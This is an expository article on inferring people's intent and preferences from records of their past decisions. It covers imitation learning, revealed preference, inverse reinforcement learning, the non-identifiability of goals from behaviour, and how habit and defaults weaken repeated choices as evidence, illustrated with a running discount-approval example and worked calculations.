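# Inferring intent from repeated past decisions in automated decision systems

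## What a decision record contains and how systems learn from it

Inferring intent from past decisions means working out what a person or organisation wants now from a record of what they decided before. Much software relies on this inference. Lenders train models on loans their staff approved, shops recommend goods based on earlier purchases, and some digital assistants act on permissions a user gave last month.

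People also infer one another's preferences from past choices. In *Theory of mind on demand*, a psychology study in which participants described other people's mental states and gave their reasons, one participant listed "Blonde women" as a best friend's preference, explaining that all his girlfriends were blonde. The inference is reasonable but could be wrong, because most of the women he met may have been blonde. A program that infers intent from a list of past decisions can make the same mistake, and it usually has less background knowledge to correct the guess.

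### The terms

A decision record is a stored entry of what someone decided in a case, along with any facts logged about the case. For example, a library might record that it waived a reader's late fee on 3 May. An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as a program that blocks a card payment abroad. The software need not make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains a rule for federal departments, includes software that only scores an application or summarises a client's file for the officer who decides. It excludes software that only checks a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age, because that step involves no human judgment.

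A choice is the observable act of taking one of the available options, such as ordering the soup instead of the salad. A preference is the person's ranking of the options, all things considered. People often use "prefer" for both. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, points out that a waiter who asks which dish a customer would prefer only wants to know which one the customer chooses, whereas a politician who prefers one policy to another has judged it better. He argues that economists mostly do, and should, use "preference" to mean a total ranking, one that includes every consideration the person thinks relevant. In his view, this ranking determines the choice unless the person makes a mistake in acting on it. But plenty of diners who rank the salad first, all things considered, make this kind of mistake and order chips when they see a plate of them pass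 the table.

A habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers, whether or not the person still wants the result. A driver heading to the beach on a Saturday who turns towards the office has acted from habit. Intent is what a person is trying to bring about in the present case. Someone buying flour today, for example, may intend to bake a birthday cake. Philosophers use "intention" more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. For software handling a request, the intention with which the person made the request matters most.

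These notions overlap in practice. Someone who unlocks the office every morning without thinking acts from habit but also intends to unlock it. Preference often depends on intent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

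### A log of discount requests

Suppose a company sells an online service and a manager decides each customer's request for a discount. The company logs the customer, the amount and the outcome, so an entry might read "customer 2208, 20 per cent, approved". The manager once approved many requests because the service had gone down. The log has no column for outages, so the outage doesn't appear in any entry.

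The outage is situational information, meaning a fact about the case that affects which decision is right, whether or not the record includes it. Anyone who reads the log a year later, or trains a model on it, sees a manager who often approves discounts.

The company could have kept a fuller log. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a record with eleven fields, including the context of the case, the software's recommendation, the final decision, the observed outcome and the reason for any override or exception. The outage would fit under the context or the exception reason. This design describes what organisations should store, but actual records are messier. Dadhich (2026) works for a company that sells memory software for AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions, such as searching files or sending messages),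 so he has a commercial interest in promoting such records. Yet he concedes in *Agentic Context Management* that people never record most of their decisions, and that the reasons they do record are often justifications after the event. For example, a manager who typed "loyal customer" into a reason field may have been thinking about the outage.

### Four uses of the same log

Suppose the company wants software that handles requests as the manager did. Imitation learning trains a model to output what the recorded decision-maker did in each situation. Each training example pairs a case, here the customer and amount, with the manager's decision. The trained model then produces a decision for a new case.

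Automated X-ray reading is a well-studied example. Kleinberg et al. (2023) describe the method in *The Inversion Problem*. Developers collect images with the diagnoses that radiologists gave, fit a model to predict what a radiologist would say about a new image, and test it against radiologists' diagnoses of images the model had not seen. Physical proof of the illness is rarely available, so developers use the radiologist's diagnosis instead. The method therefore assumes that the recorded decisions were good, or at least worth repeating. Kleinberg et al. doubt that they always are. They cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start, and they know of no system for automating medical judgments that allows for fatigue. As far as they know, developers typically do not even collect the number of hours the radiologist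 had worked. Like the outage in the discount log, those hours may help explain the recorded decisions.

A model can also copy an indefensible pattern. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that rejects women because it mimics the features of an existing male-dominated workforce.

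Preference inference aims at something the log does not contain, namely how much the decision-maker values the different results. It estimates the preferences that would explain the recorded choices, given a model of how people choose. The analyst has to supply the options, the effects of each option and the option that the person took. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, set out a standard version. Every effect has a utility for the person, a number for how much they value it, and the utility U of an option is the sum over its effects. With n options, the person picks option j with probability

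P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ)]

so that better options are likelier but never certain. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards: the analyst starts with a guess about the utilities and shifts it towards the values that would have made the observed choice likely.

Suppose a person can choose either a bag of four different candies or a bag with one candy of a fifth kind. If every candy were worth 1 to them, the formula would give a probability of about 95 per cent that they choose the larger bag. Choosing the single candy would therefore be unlikely if the values were equal, and is better explained by a strong liking for that candy. Choosing the larger bag reveals little about how much they like any one candy in it, since nearly everybody would take four candies over one.

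Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. They gave 43 students 47 such decisions, printed on cards, and asked them to sort the cards by how strongly each suggested that the decision-maker liked a particular candy. The full model's rankings differed from the students' average ranking by 2.3 places on average. Two simpler models, each using only one component of the Bayesian calculation, differed by 7.0 and 17.8 places. So people seem to interpret choices roughly as the model does. The experiment could not test whether the preferences they infer are correct, because the cards did not reflect any real person's liking for candy.

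Preference inference assumes that people tend to choose what they value more, and that the analyst knows what the other options were. Logs often omit those options. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) describes a purchasing record that shows supplier A was eligible but contains nothing about suppliers B and C. If A later becomes ineligible, the record lacks the facts needed to choose a replacement. It is also no evidence that anyone preferred A to B. The discount log has the same gap, since it does not show whether the manager could have offered a free month instead.

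Predicting a person's next answer is less ambitious. It uses the person's history to forecast, for instance, how likely the manager is to approve the next request. Imitation learning may produce the same model, but the company then acts on the model's output as if the manager had made the decision. When the output is used only as a forecast, the manager can still decide otherwise.

A forecaster can ignore the reasons behind past decisions as long as those reasons continue to operate as before. *PraMem* (2026), for example, instructs a language model to predict a user's behaviour and gives it the user's history with two kinds of notes, one on the user's patterns and one on mistakes the model tends to make about that user. The notes on patterns list preferences and habits under a single heading. This is reasonable for forecasting, because a habit predicts behaviour as well as a preference does,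 and sometimes better.

Retrieval does not use a trained model of the decision-maker. When a request arrives, a language-model agent searches the store for similar past cases and reads them before it acts. In *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), the system selects the closest records by similarity score and places them in the model's prompt as worked examples, with actions to encourage and actions to discourage. The output is a decision in the new case. This method assumes that cases which score as similar share whatever made the old decision right. Two requests for 20 per cent from customers of the same size would score as nearly identical, even if only one customer had suffered the outage.

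### What will they do, what do they prefer, what do they want now

People consult a decision record to find out what someone will probably do, what they prefer, or what they want done in the current case. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Kleinberg et al. imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more. The owner cannot resist Doritos and so keeps only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones. It correctly predicts that the owner will eat a large bag if one is there, but it gets the owner's preference wrong, because the owner, all things considered, prefers having a few small bags to a shelf of large ones. The example can be extended to an owner who leaves tomorrow for two weeks abroad and wants no Doritos in this week's order.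 Even a pantry that had inferred the owner's usual preference perfectly would still order small bags, because the record of past snacks doesn't include the trip.

The pantry is fictional, but Kleinberg et al. also report a 2022 audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's main feed ranks friends' posts by the predicted chance that the user will engage with them. For white users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower (and the reverse for Black users), even after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the content. When the auditors asked users, they appeared to value both groups' posts equally. People may answer survey questions about race in ways that make them look good, so the true gap between the feed's ranking and users' preferences could be smaller than it looks, though it is probably not zero.

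Of the four uses, imitation learning and prediction most directly address what a person will do. Preference inference addresses what they prefer, provided its model of how people choose is sound. Retrieval shows what someone did in a similar-looking case. Using any of the four to infer what a person intends now requires facts about the present case, which the system may never have received.

The gap matters more as assistants do more. Someone can scroll past a post that their feed wrongly recommends, but an assistant that misjudges them in the same way may wrongly buy, book or reply on their behalf. Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT already keep memories of their users, as Dadhich notes. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and two universities, expect that assistants will next act on a memory that spans a person's apps and chatbots. They built *PersonaMem-v3*, a test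 of personalised assistants, from more than a million anonymised social media events. In nearly 64 per cent of those events, the user skipped a post. A skip may mean dislike, distraction or an interruption, so Jiang and colleagues draw no conclusion about a user from a single skip.

Organisations are also accumulating records. California's new rules require employers to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years. *Mem++* (2026) describes organisations where language-model agents take part in months-long decisions across many teams, and where humans and agents both write the shared history used in later decisions. If the discount company hands approvals to an agent, next year's log will mix the agent's decisions with the manager's, and nobody will be able to tell them apart unless someone adds a column showing who made each one.

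## From choices to preferences: what has to be assumed

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that relied only on what people buy and at what prices. Earlier theories started from utility, which nobody could observe. In his theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals that they prefer the one they bought. Economists call this revealed preference, and software that infers preferences from past decisions usually relies on some version of it.

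### Consistent choices

Inferring preferences from purchases requires the purchases to be consistent. Samuelson's condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who buys basket A when they could have afforded B never buys B when they could have afforded A.

Suppose a woman spends £10 a week on tea and coffee. In week one tea costs £1 a cup and coffee £2, and she buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. She could have had 4 teas and 2 coffees for £8, so by Samuelson's reasoning she prefers the basket she bought. In week two the prices swap. If she now buys 4 teas and 2 coffees, she violates the axiom, because her old basket would have cost only £8. If she buys 2 teas and 6 coffees instead, she satisfies it, because although she could have bought her old basket again, the new one would have cost £14 in week one and was beyond her budget.

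A shopper who violates the axiom can't be following one fixed ranking of baskets, unless the ranking has ties. Satisfying the axiom proves much less, since the manager in the discount example satisfies it by approving every request and would also satisfy it by refusing every request.

A person can also choose inconsistently without making a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person who has no ranking between two options, as someone might with careers in music and law. If a system forces her to pick, she may pick music one day and law the next. An analyst who assumes that everyone ranks everything will wrongly attribute the change to error.

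### Beliefs and menus

Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In his example, Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with her. Similarly, a manager might approve a 20 per cent discount because they wrongly believe that a rival has offered the customer 30 per cent. Samuelson could reasonably assume that shoppers know what tea is, but lenders and doctors are often wrong about the case in front of them.

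An analyst can recover beliefs from choices if the preferences are already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, describes a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what servers believe about their chances when they serve in different directions. They assumed that servers want to win the game, which is almost certainly true, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. Without an assumption about the goal, they could not have told whether an odd serve reflected an unusual belief or an unusual goal.

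This trade-off is sometimes only partial. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people for whom gathering information takes effort. In its benchmark case, which leaves out unobserved differences between people, an analyst can recover one part of the utility function even if the person's beliefs are mistaken and unknown to the analyst. The analyst can recover only certain features of another part without knowing what the person believed beforehand.

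Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, objected that the menu can change what an option means. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. The guest's choice between an apple and nothing reverses when a second apple is added, which violates the weak axiom even though the guest's manners haven't changed. Similarly, the discount manager might refuse a 20 per cent discount when it is the largest on the form but approve it when the form goes up to 40.

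Defenders of revealed preference reply that the analyst described the options badly, since "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple" are different acts. This seems right about the guest. But an analyst who may redescribe the options whenever choices look inconsistent can make any record consistent, so the axiom rules nothing out. Someone has to decide which differences between menus matter to the chooser, because the choices alone don't show this.

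### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. make a similar complaint about machine learning. They call a task an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state that the data don't measure directly. They compare this to the situation of a submarine commander who can't see out and knows only how long sound waves take to return. To turn those times into distances, the commander needs physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting clicks and purchases similarly requires a psychological theory, but this is easier to miss because the meaning of a click seems obvious.

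The smart pantry predicted what its owner would eat but failed at the inversion problem, which is to infer what the owner wanted from what the owner ate. Each large bag of Doritos the owner ate increased the confidence of the forecast, but the data could not have shown that the owner wished the bags were smaller.

For the radiologist, the relevant gap is between what she says about an X-ray and what her expertise would support. The gap can come from tiredness or from the gambler's fallacy, where she may feel that a positive X-ray is due after several clear ones in a row. A model that has copied these errors will still score well if it is tested on more diagnoses by radiologists with the same weaknesses.

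The gap is easier to see when someone has written the goal down. Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider, so software trained on their calls would learn the oval. Kleinberg et al. cite work by Pierson and colleagues on knee pain, where algorithms usually learn from clinicians' judgments of the knee and not from the patient's pain. Clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients, so software that copies their judgments will miss those problems too.

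Kleinberg et al. define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition assumes that deliberate choices reflect preferences better than less deliberate ones. But someone who plans an austere week and then enjoys breaking the plan has not obviously made a mistake. The assumption is probably right for eating Doritos but less clearly right for, say, a person who keeps putting off a party to work.

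### The Facebook audit

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2022) tests whether hasty behaviour makes an algorithm more biased. It compares Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which ranks possible new friends by the predicted chance that the user will connect with them. People scroll through posts quickly and choose friends with more thought. If quick choices contain a bias that users wouldn't endorse on reflection, Feed should learn more of it.

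The study found this pattern. One audit found a racial gap in Feed in the United States, and a second found that Hindu users in India saw posts by Muslim friends much lower down. People You May Know did not show the same gaps. In a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender system, time pressure on users seemed to increase the bias.

The comparison between the two algorithms is only suggestive, because choosing a friend differs from skimming a post in more ways than speed. The laboratory experiment helps because it varied time pressure directly. Kleinberg et al., who summarise the audit, give the direction of these effects but not their size. Still, the evidence fits the view that careful choices are a better guide to preferences than hasty ones, even when the same company records both.

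Kleinberg et al. suggest using this difference. A platform could compare clicks with slower behaviour, such as reading an article to the end, and be suspicious of content where the two differ. It could also survey a small sample of users and use their answers to interpret everyone else's clicks. A modest version of this approach has already worked in web search. Eye-tracking studies showed that people tend to click on results near the top even when better ones are further down, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for this tendency.

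### One record, three choosers

Search engines could make that correction because researchers had measured the error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer who knows nothing in advance about a person's errors cannot rule out any goal from the person's behaviour alone.

The argument begins with an ideal observer who knows the environment completely and the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. No log contains this much information. The observer would learn nothing from watching the person longer, because the observer can already predict every act.

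They then treat the policy as the result of a goal and a way of choosing. The goal is a reward function R, which gives a number to every action in every situation. The way of choosing is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. If π is the policy, then p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R, but can use behaviour only to test whether a proposed planner and reward function together produce π.

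For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that always produces π, whatever the reward function. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with any goal, given a suitable assumption about how the person chooses.

A small example shows why this is hard to dismiss as a trick, even though nobody believes that people have planners like that. Suppose the discount log contains ten requests and the manager approved them all. Let R equal 1 for approving a request and 0 for refusing it. Three quite different managers could have produced this log.

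| Manager | Goal | Way of choosing | Decisions this predicts | What would serve the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | R: approving scores 1, refusing 0 | Takes the option with the highest score | 10 approvals | Approve |
| Perverse | −R: approving scores −1, refusing 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score | 10 approvals | Refuse |
| Rule-follower | None: every option scores 0 | Approves whatever the scores are | 10 approvals | Nothing, since no result is better than another |

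All three fit the manager's past decisions perfectly, and software meant to advance the manager's goal would have to be built for the right one. The rational manager is a questionable default because its reward function gives a point for whatever the manager did, so it describes someone who wants exactly what they do and never errs. The smart pantry relied on this assumption about its owner.

An eleventh approval doesn't help distinguish the three managers, because all of them would have given it. A refusal doesn't help either. If the manager turns down a customer who hasn't paid, the analyst can change R so that refusing scores higher for customers in arrears, flip its sign for the perverse manager as before, and add an exception to the rule. The same goes for observing the manager in a new job.

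*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a statistical version of the point. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same archive about a person, but the person wants different things in each. A procedure that uses only the archive has the same data in both worlds, so its probabilities of being right in each can't add up to more than 1. At least one of them is therefore a half or less, so in the worst case the procedure does no better than a coin toss, however long the archive grows. A reliable statement of preference from the person could settle the matter, as could an experiment or a justified assumption that excludes one of the worlds.

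Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to break ties, doesn't eliminate the perverse manager. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. A short program can recover the policy from any pair that fits by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can also build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can get. Whatever the true pair is, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra characters, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

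The result depends on using a reasonable programming language. Only someone who already knew the true explanation could design a language that expresses it in one character.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the three in the table, because it would have to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of their choices would have to include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, not proof, but the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

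The stakes could be high for a system that acts on its guess. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a result by Everitt and colleagues about a machine that can't narrow down the goal it should serve. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall on some possible goal is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. These assumptions, rather than anything in the ten approvals, would lead almost everyone to dismiss the perverse manager immediately.

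### Rational choosers are ambiguous too

Assuming that the manager is rational rules out the perverse manager and the rule-follower, but it doesn't determine the reward function. Rawat and Rust explain why for models in which a person weighs present rewards against future ones. In these models, we can infer from choice frequencies only the total difference in value between options, including future rewards, and not how much of that difference comes from the present reward.

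Suppose the manager approves 90 per cent of requests of a certain kind. An analyst can set the reward for approving to log 0.9, about −0.11, and the reward for refusing to log 0.1, about −2.30. The exponential formula from the candy example then gives exactly 90 per cent approvals, but the analyst has learned nothing beyond that rate.

The problem shows up when circumstances change. Perhaps the manager approved so many discounts because customers who were refused tended to leave, and the company lost their fees for the next year. If the company then moves everyone to three-year contracts, a manager with that motive will approve fewer discounts. Using the same rewards, the analyst will still predict a 90 per cent approval rate, because those rewards place value on the approval itself.

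There are infinitely many reward functions like this. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s, β the weight the person gives to the next period, and p(s′ | s, a) the chance that situation s′ comes next. Then for any function h that gives a number to each situation, the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

with the sum taken over every possible next situation s′, produces the same behaviour as r. Choosing h amounts to moving value between the present and the future in a way that cancels out over time. It generally stops cancelling when the chances p change, as they do under the new contracts.

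Observing the person in more than one environment helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to fix the rewards, up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in each. The discount company would need records from before and after the new contracts. The proof works because the analyst assumes that the manager is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't assume this, so even knowing the manager's behaviour in every environment doesn't help.

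A common alternative is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every situation, for instance that refusing is always worth zero. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous". Refusing a customer who then gets angry is probably worse than refusing one who doesn't mind. If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit past decisions perfectly but still mispredict what happens after a change.

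Preference inference can still be useful with assumptions like these. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most drivers want to arrive soon and know roughly how, so assuming near-rationality probably does little harm in this case. Economists also use inferred preferences to study policies that nobody has tried. Denmark's tax on new cars had long been very high, with little variation to learn from, so a model that only copied past purchases could not have predicted the effects of other tax rates. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what car owners prefer and used those estimates to simulate other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most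 Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut emissions.

A good fit isn't enough to support the claim that Danes would be better off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a learned reward doesn't measure people's welfare unless there is a reason to interpret it that way. The log-frequency rewards above, for example, fit perfectly but would be useless for measuring welfare.

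### Assuming particular mistakes

Standard models treat mistakes as random. If the pantry's owner empties a large bag of Doritos thirty nights in a row, random error is a poor explanation, so the inferred preference for large bags is strong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead models specific kinds of mistakes and infers them together with the preferences.

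One of these mistakes is hyperbolic discounting, a strong pull towards whatever is available immediately. Kleinberg et al. describe someone who would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, but would take $10 next Sunday over $5 next Saturday. Suppose the pantry's owner still did the shopping, and bought small bags on Saturday but ate whatever was in the house on Tuesday. A model with only random errors has to treat one of these habits as noise. A model with hyperbolic discounting explains both by assuming that the owner prefers to eat a little, but is more tempted by an open bag at home on Tuesday than by a bag in the shop on Saturday. Because the smart pantry has taken over the shopping, it no longer collects the choices that would have shown this.

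This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the data would also fit the assumption that the owner is too timid in the shop and chooses well on the sofa. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman decide in advance which patterns count as mistakes, but they state that assumption openly, so other people can dispute it.

The assumption can also be wrong. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers know that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications but have done little work on how much this matters. The paper aims to establish exactly which errors in the model still allow a sound inference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this work and cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards and a more accurate model reduced them.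 So even a rough, incomplete correction for a known bias can be worth making.

The right model may also depend on how experienced the person is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well. If the analyst assumes only that the person's average shortfall disappears with practice, the choices reveal the best action in each situation but generally not how the other actions compare, because once the person stops taking bad options, their choices don't show how bad those options were. The analyst can recover more by assuming that worse mistakes are rarer, as in the exponential formula. But people follow that formula perfectly only if they can estimate the value of every option perfectly, which a learner can't do.

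### Hard cases reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that preferences can be easier to infer from decisions made under uncertainty, even though the analyst then has to consider what the person knew as well as what they wanted. They study yes-or-no decisions where one answer is correct but the person may not know which. A doctor in an emergency department, for example, has to decide whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack.

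The analyst wants to infer how the person weighs the two possible mistakes. Let c be the loss from saying yes when the correct answer is no, and 1 − c the loss from saying no when the correct answer is yes. If q is the probability that yes is correct, saying yes has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and saying no has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Saying yes is at least as good whenever q ≥ c. The preference is therefore the threshold c, which the analyst can find by looking for the probability at which the person's answers change.

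In the discount example, suppose the manager wants to give discounts only to customers who would otherwise leave. If the manager refuses a customer with a 35 per cent chance of leaving and approves one with a 45 per cent chance, the threshold c lies between 0.35 and 0.45. At c = 0.4, losing a customer is one and a half times as bad as giving a needless discount. If every customer were certain to stay or certain to leave, any sensible manager would make the same decisions whatever the value of c, so we could not infer c from the log. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty no method can locate the threshold, however many decisions it has.

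To find the threshold c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the analyst needs about log(2/δ)/(kε) decisions, where k measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then k is 1, and 74 decisions will locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the analyst needs 738, so even a long record of decisions can be nearly useless for locating the threshold if most of the cases are easy.

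The method works for some imperfect decision-makers, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. The number of decisions needed barely changes if the analyst knows which facts the doctor uses, but it grows much faster with the required precision if the analyst also has to infer them. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using the method to check for unfair treatment, because a doctor with different thresholds for insured and uninsured patients is weighing the same mistakes differently for each group.

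This is an advance on the ten approvals, but it depends on assumptions that the table did not require. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes the perverse manager. They also assume that the analyst knows how likely each answer was to be correct, given what the decision-maker saw. They acknowledge that analysts rarely know this in practice, and missing facts in the log make it even harder to know. Finally, a manager who was told to approve anyone with a 40 per cent chance of leaving would show the same threshold without caring about the customers.

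### Close calls and hidden differences

Language-model developers rely heavily on inferred preferences. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a model to predict their choices. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a single score and assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If people split evenly between two answers, Bradley–Terry treats the answers as equally good.

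Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split has another possible cause. One answer may be much worse in a way that few people notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent explanation. Xing's model is

log-odds of choosing an answer = η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better the answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the person pays, and η is a tendency that has nothing to do with quality, such as a taste for a familiar format. The verdicts reveal only the total. With η at zero, a total of 1 could mean a small difference that people see clearly (Δ = 1, β = 1) or a large one that they mostly miss (Δ = 10, β = 0.1). If η can take any value, then any scores fit any verdicts, because η can make up the difference. The argument closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, and more verdicts of the same kind don't help here either.

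Uneven attention can even put the best option in second place. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B about 60 per cent of the time, A over C about 60 per cent, and B over C about 88 per cent, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B but harder to see next to A. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model that fits one score to each option ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

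Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models' answers. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. If a single score per model explained the votes, inconsistency around loops of models would still account for about 2.5 per cent of the variation on average, because of sampling noise. The actual figure was 4.2 per cent, which is unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, and it got weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. He notes that pooling votes from different people on different questions could produce the same pattern. So the votes seem to conflict with a single score, but they don't establish that attention is the reason.

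His evidence on response times is more useful for designing a log. He reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference each time. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time carried some. People averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Judging angles is not the same as judging answers, and people may be quick because they are careless. Even so, response times are easy to record and may help to separate a close call from a difference that people struggled to see.

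### Which ambiguities matter

An analyst doesn't always need to find the one true reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity about the reward function as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so an analyst who only wants to know the best action can ignore the scale.

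By this test, a company that wants to forecast the next decision under the same conditions can treat the three managers in the table as interchangeable. A company that wants software to pursue the manager's goal needs to tell them apart, since the rational manager's goal calls for approving and the perverse manager's for refusing. For the move to three-year contracts, the company can rule out the perverse manager on common sense, but it still needs to know whether the manager valued the approvals themselves or the customers they kept. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new conditions hold for every reward function that fits, so it can be worth checking whether the prediction in question is one of them before collecting more data.

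Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. So if a company stores only monthly approval rates and deletes the individual decisions, it can't use those rates to answer any question that it couldn't answer from the full log. It may also no longer be able to answer some questions that it could have answered from the log, such as where the manager's threshold lies.

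## Why repetition is weak evidence: habit, defaults and inertia

Preference inference usually treats every recorded choice as a fresh decision. For example, when Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions are needed to locate a doctor's threshold, they assume that she judges each patient separately. But many entries in a decision record exist only because of an earlier entry. A gym membership that renews every month for two years produces 24 recorded payments, but the member may have made only one decision.

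### Twenty identical choices

Suppose a receptionist orders lunch for her office every Friday from one of two caterers, A and B. The log shows twenty orders in a row from A, and an analyst wants to know which caterer she prefers. Assume that whenever she thinks about the choice, she picks her favourite with probability 0.8. In the other 20% of cases, she makes a mistake or her favourite has no slots left.

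When she considers an order, she chooses A with probability 0.8 if she prefers A and 0.2 if she prefers B, so one considered order from A favours "prefers A" by 4 to 1. If she considers all twenty orders independently, the factors multiply, and the record favours "prefers A" by 4²⁰, or about 10¹² to 1.

Now suppose that after the first order she simply presses "order again" with probability 0.9, and otherwise chooses afresh. After an order from A, the probability that the next order also goes to A is

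0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if she prefers A

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if she prefers B

Each repeat therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers A by only 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. The first order multiplies the odds by 4, and the nineteen repeats together multiply them by about 3.3, which is less than one more considered order would have done. The whole record multiplies the odds by 4 × (0.98/0.92)¹⁹, or about 13, so an analyst who began with no idea which caterer she preferred should now be about 93 per cent confident that it is A.

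Defaults weaken the evidence further. If the ordering website had preselected A and the receptionist never chose it, the factor of 4 also disappears. The odds then fall to 3.3 to 1, and the analyst's confidence to 77 per cent.

These results depend heavily on how often she merely repeats the last order:

| Chance that an order merely repeats the last one | Odds that she prefers A, after twenty orders from A | Repeats that equal one fresh choice |
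|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10¹² to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 8,900 to 1 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | about 13 to 1 | 22 |
| 0.99 | about 4.5 to 1 | 230 |

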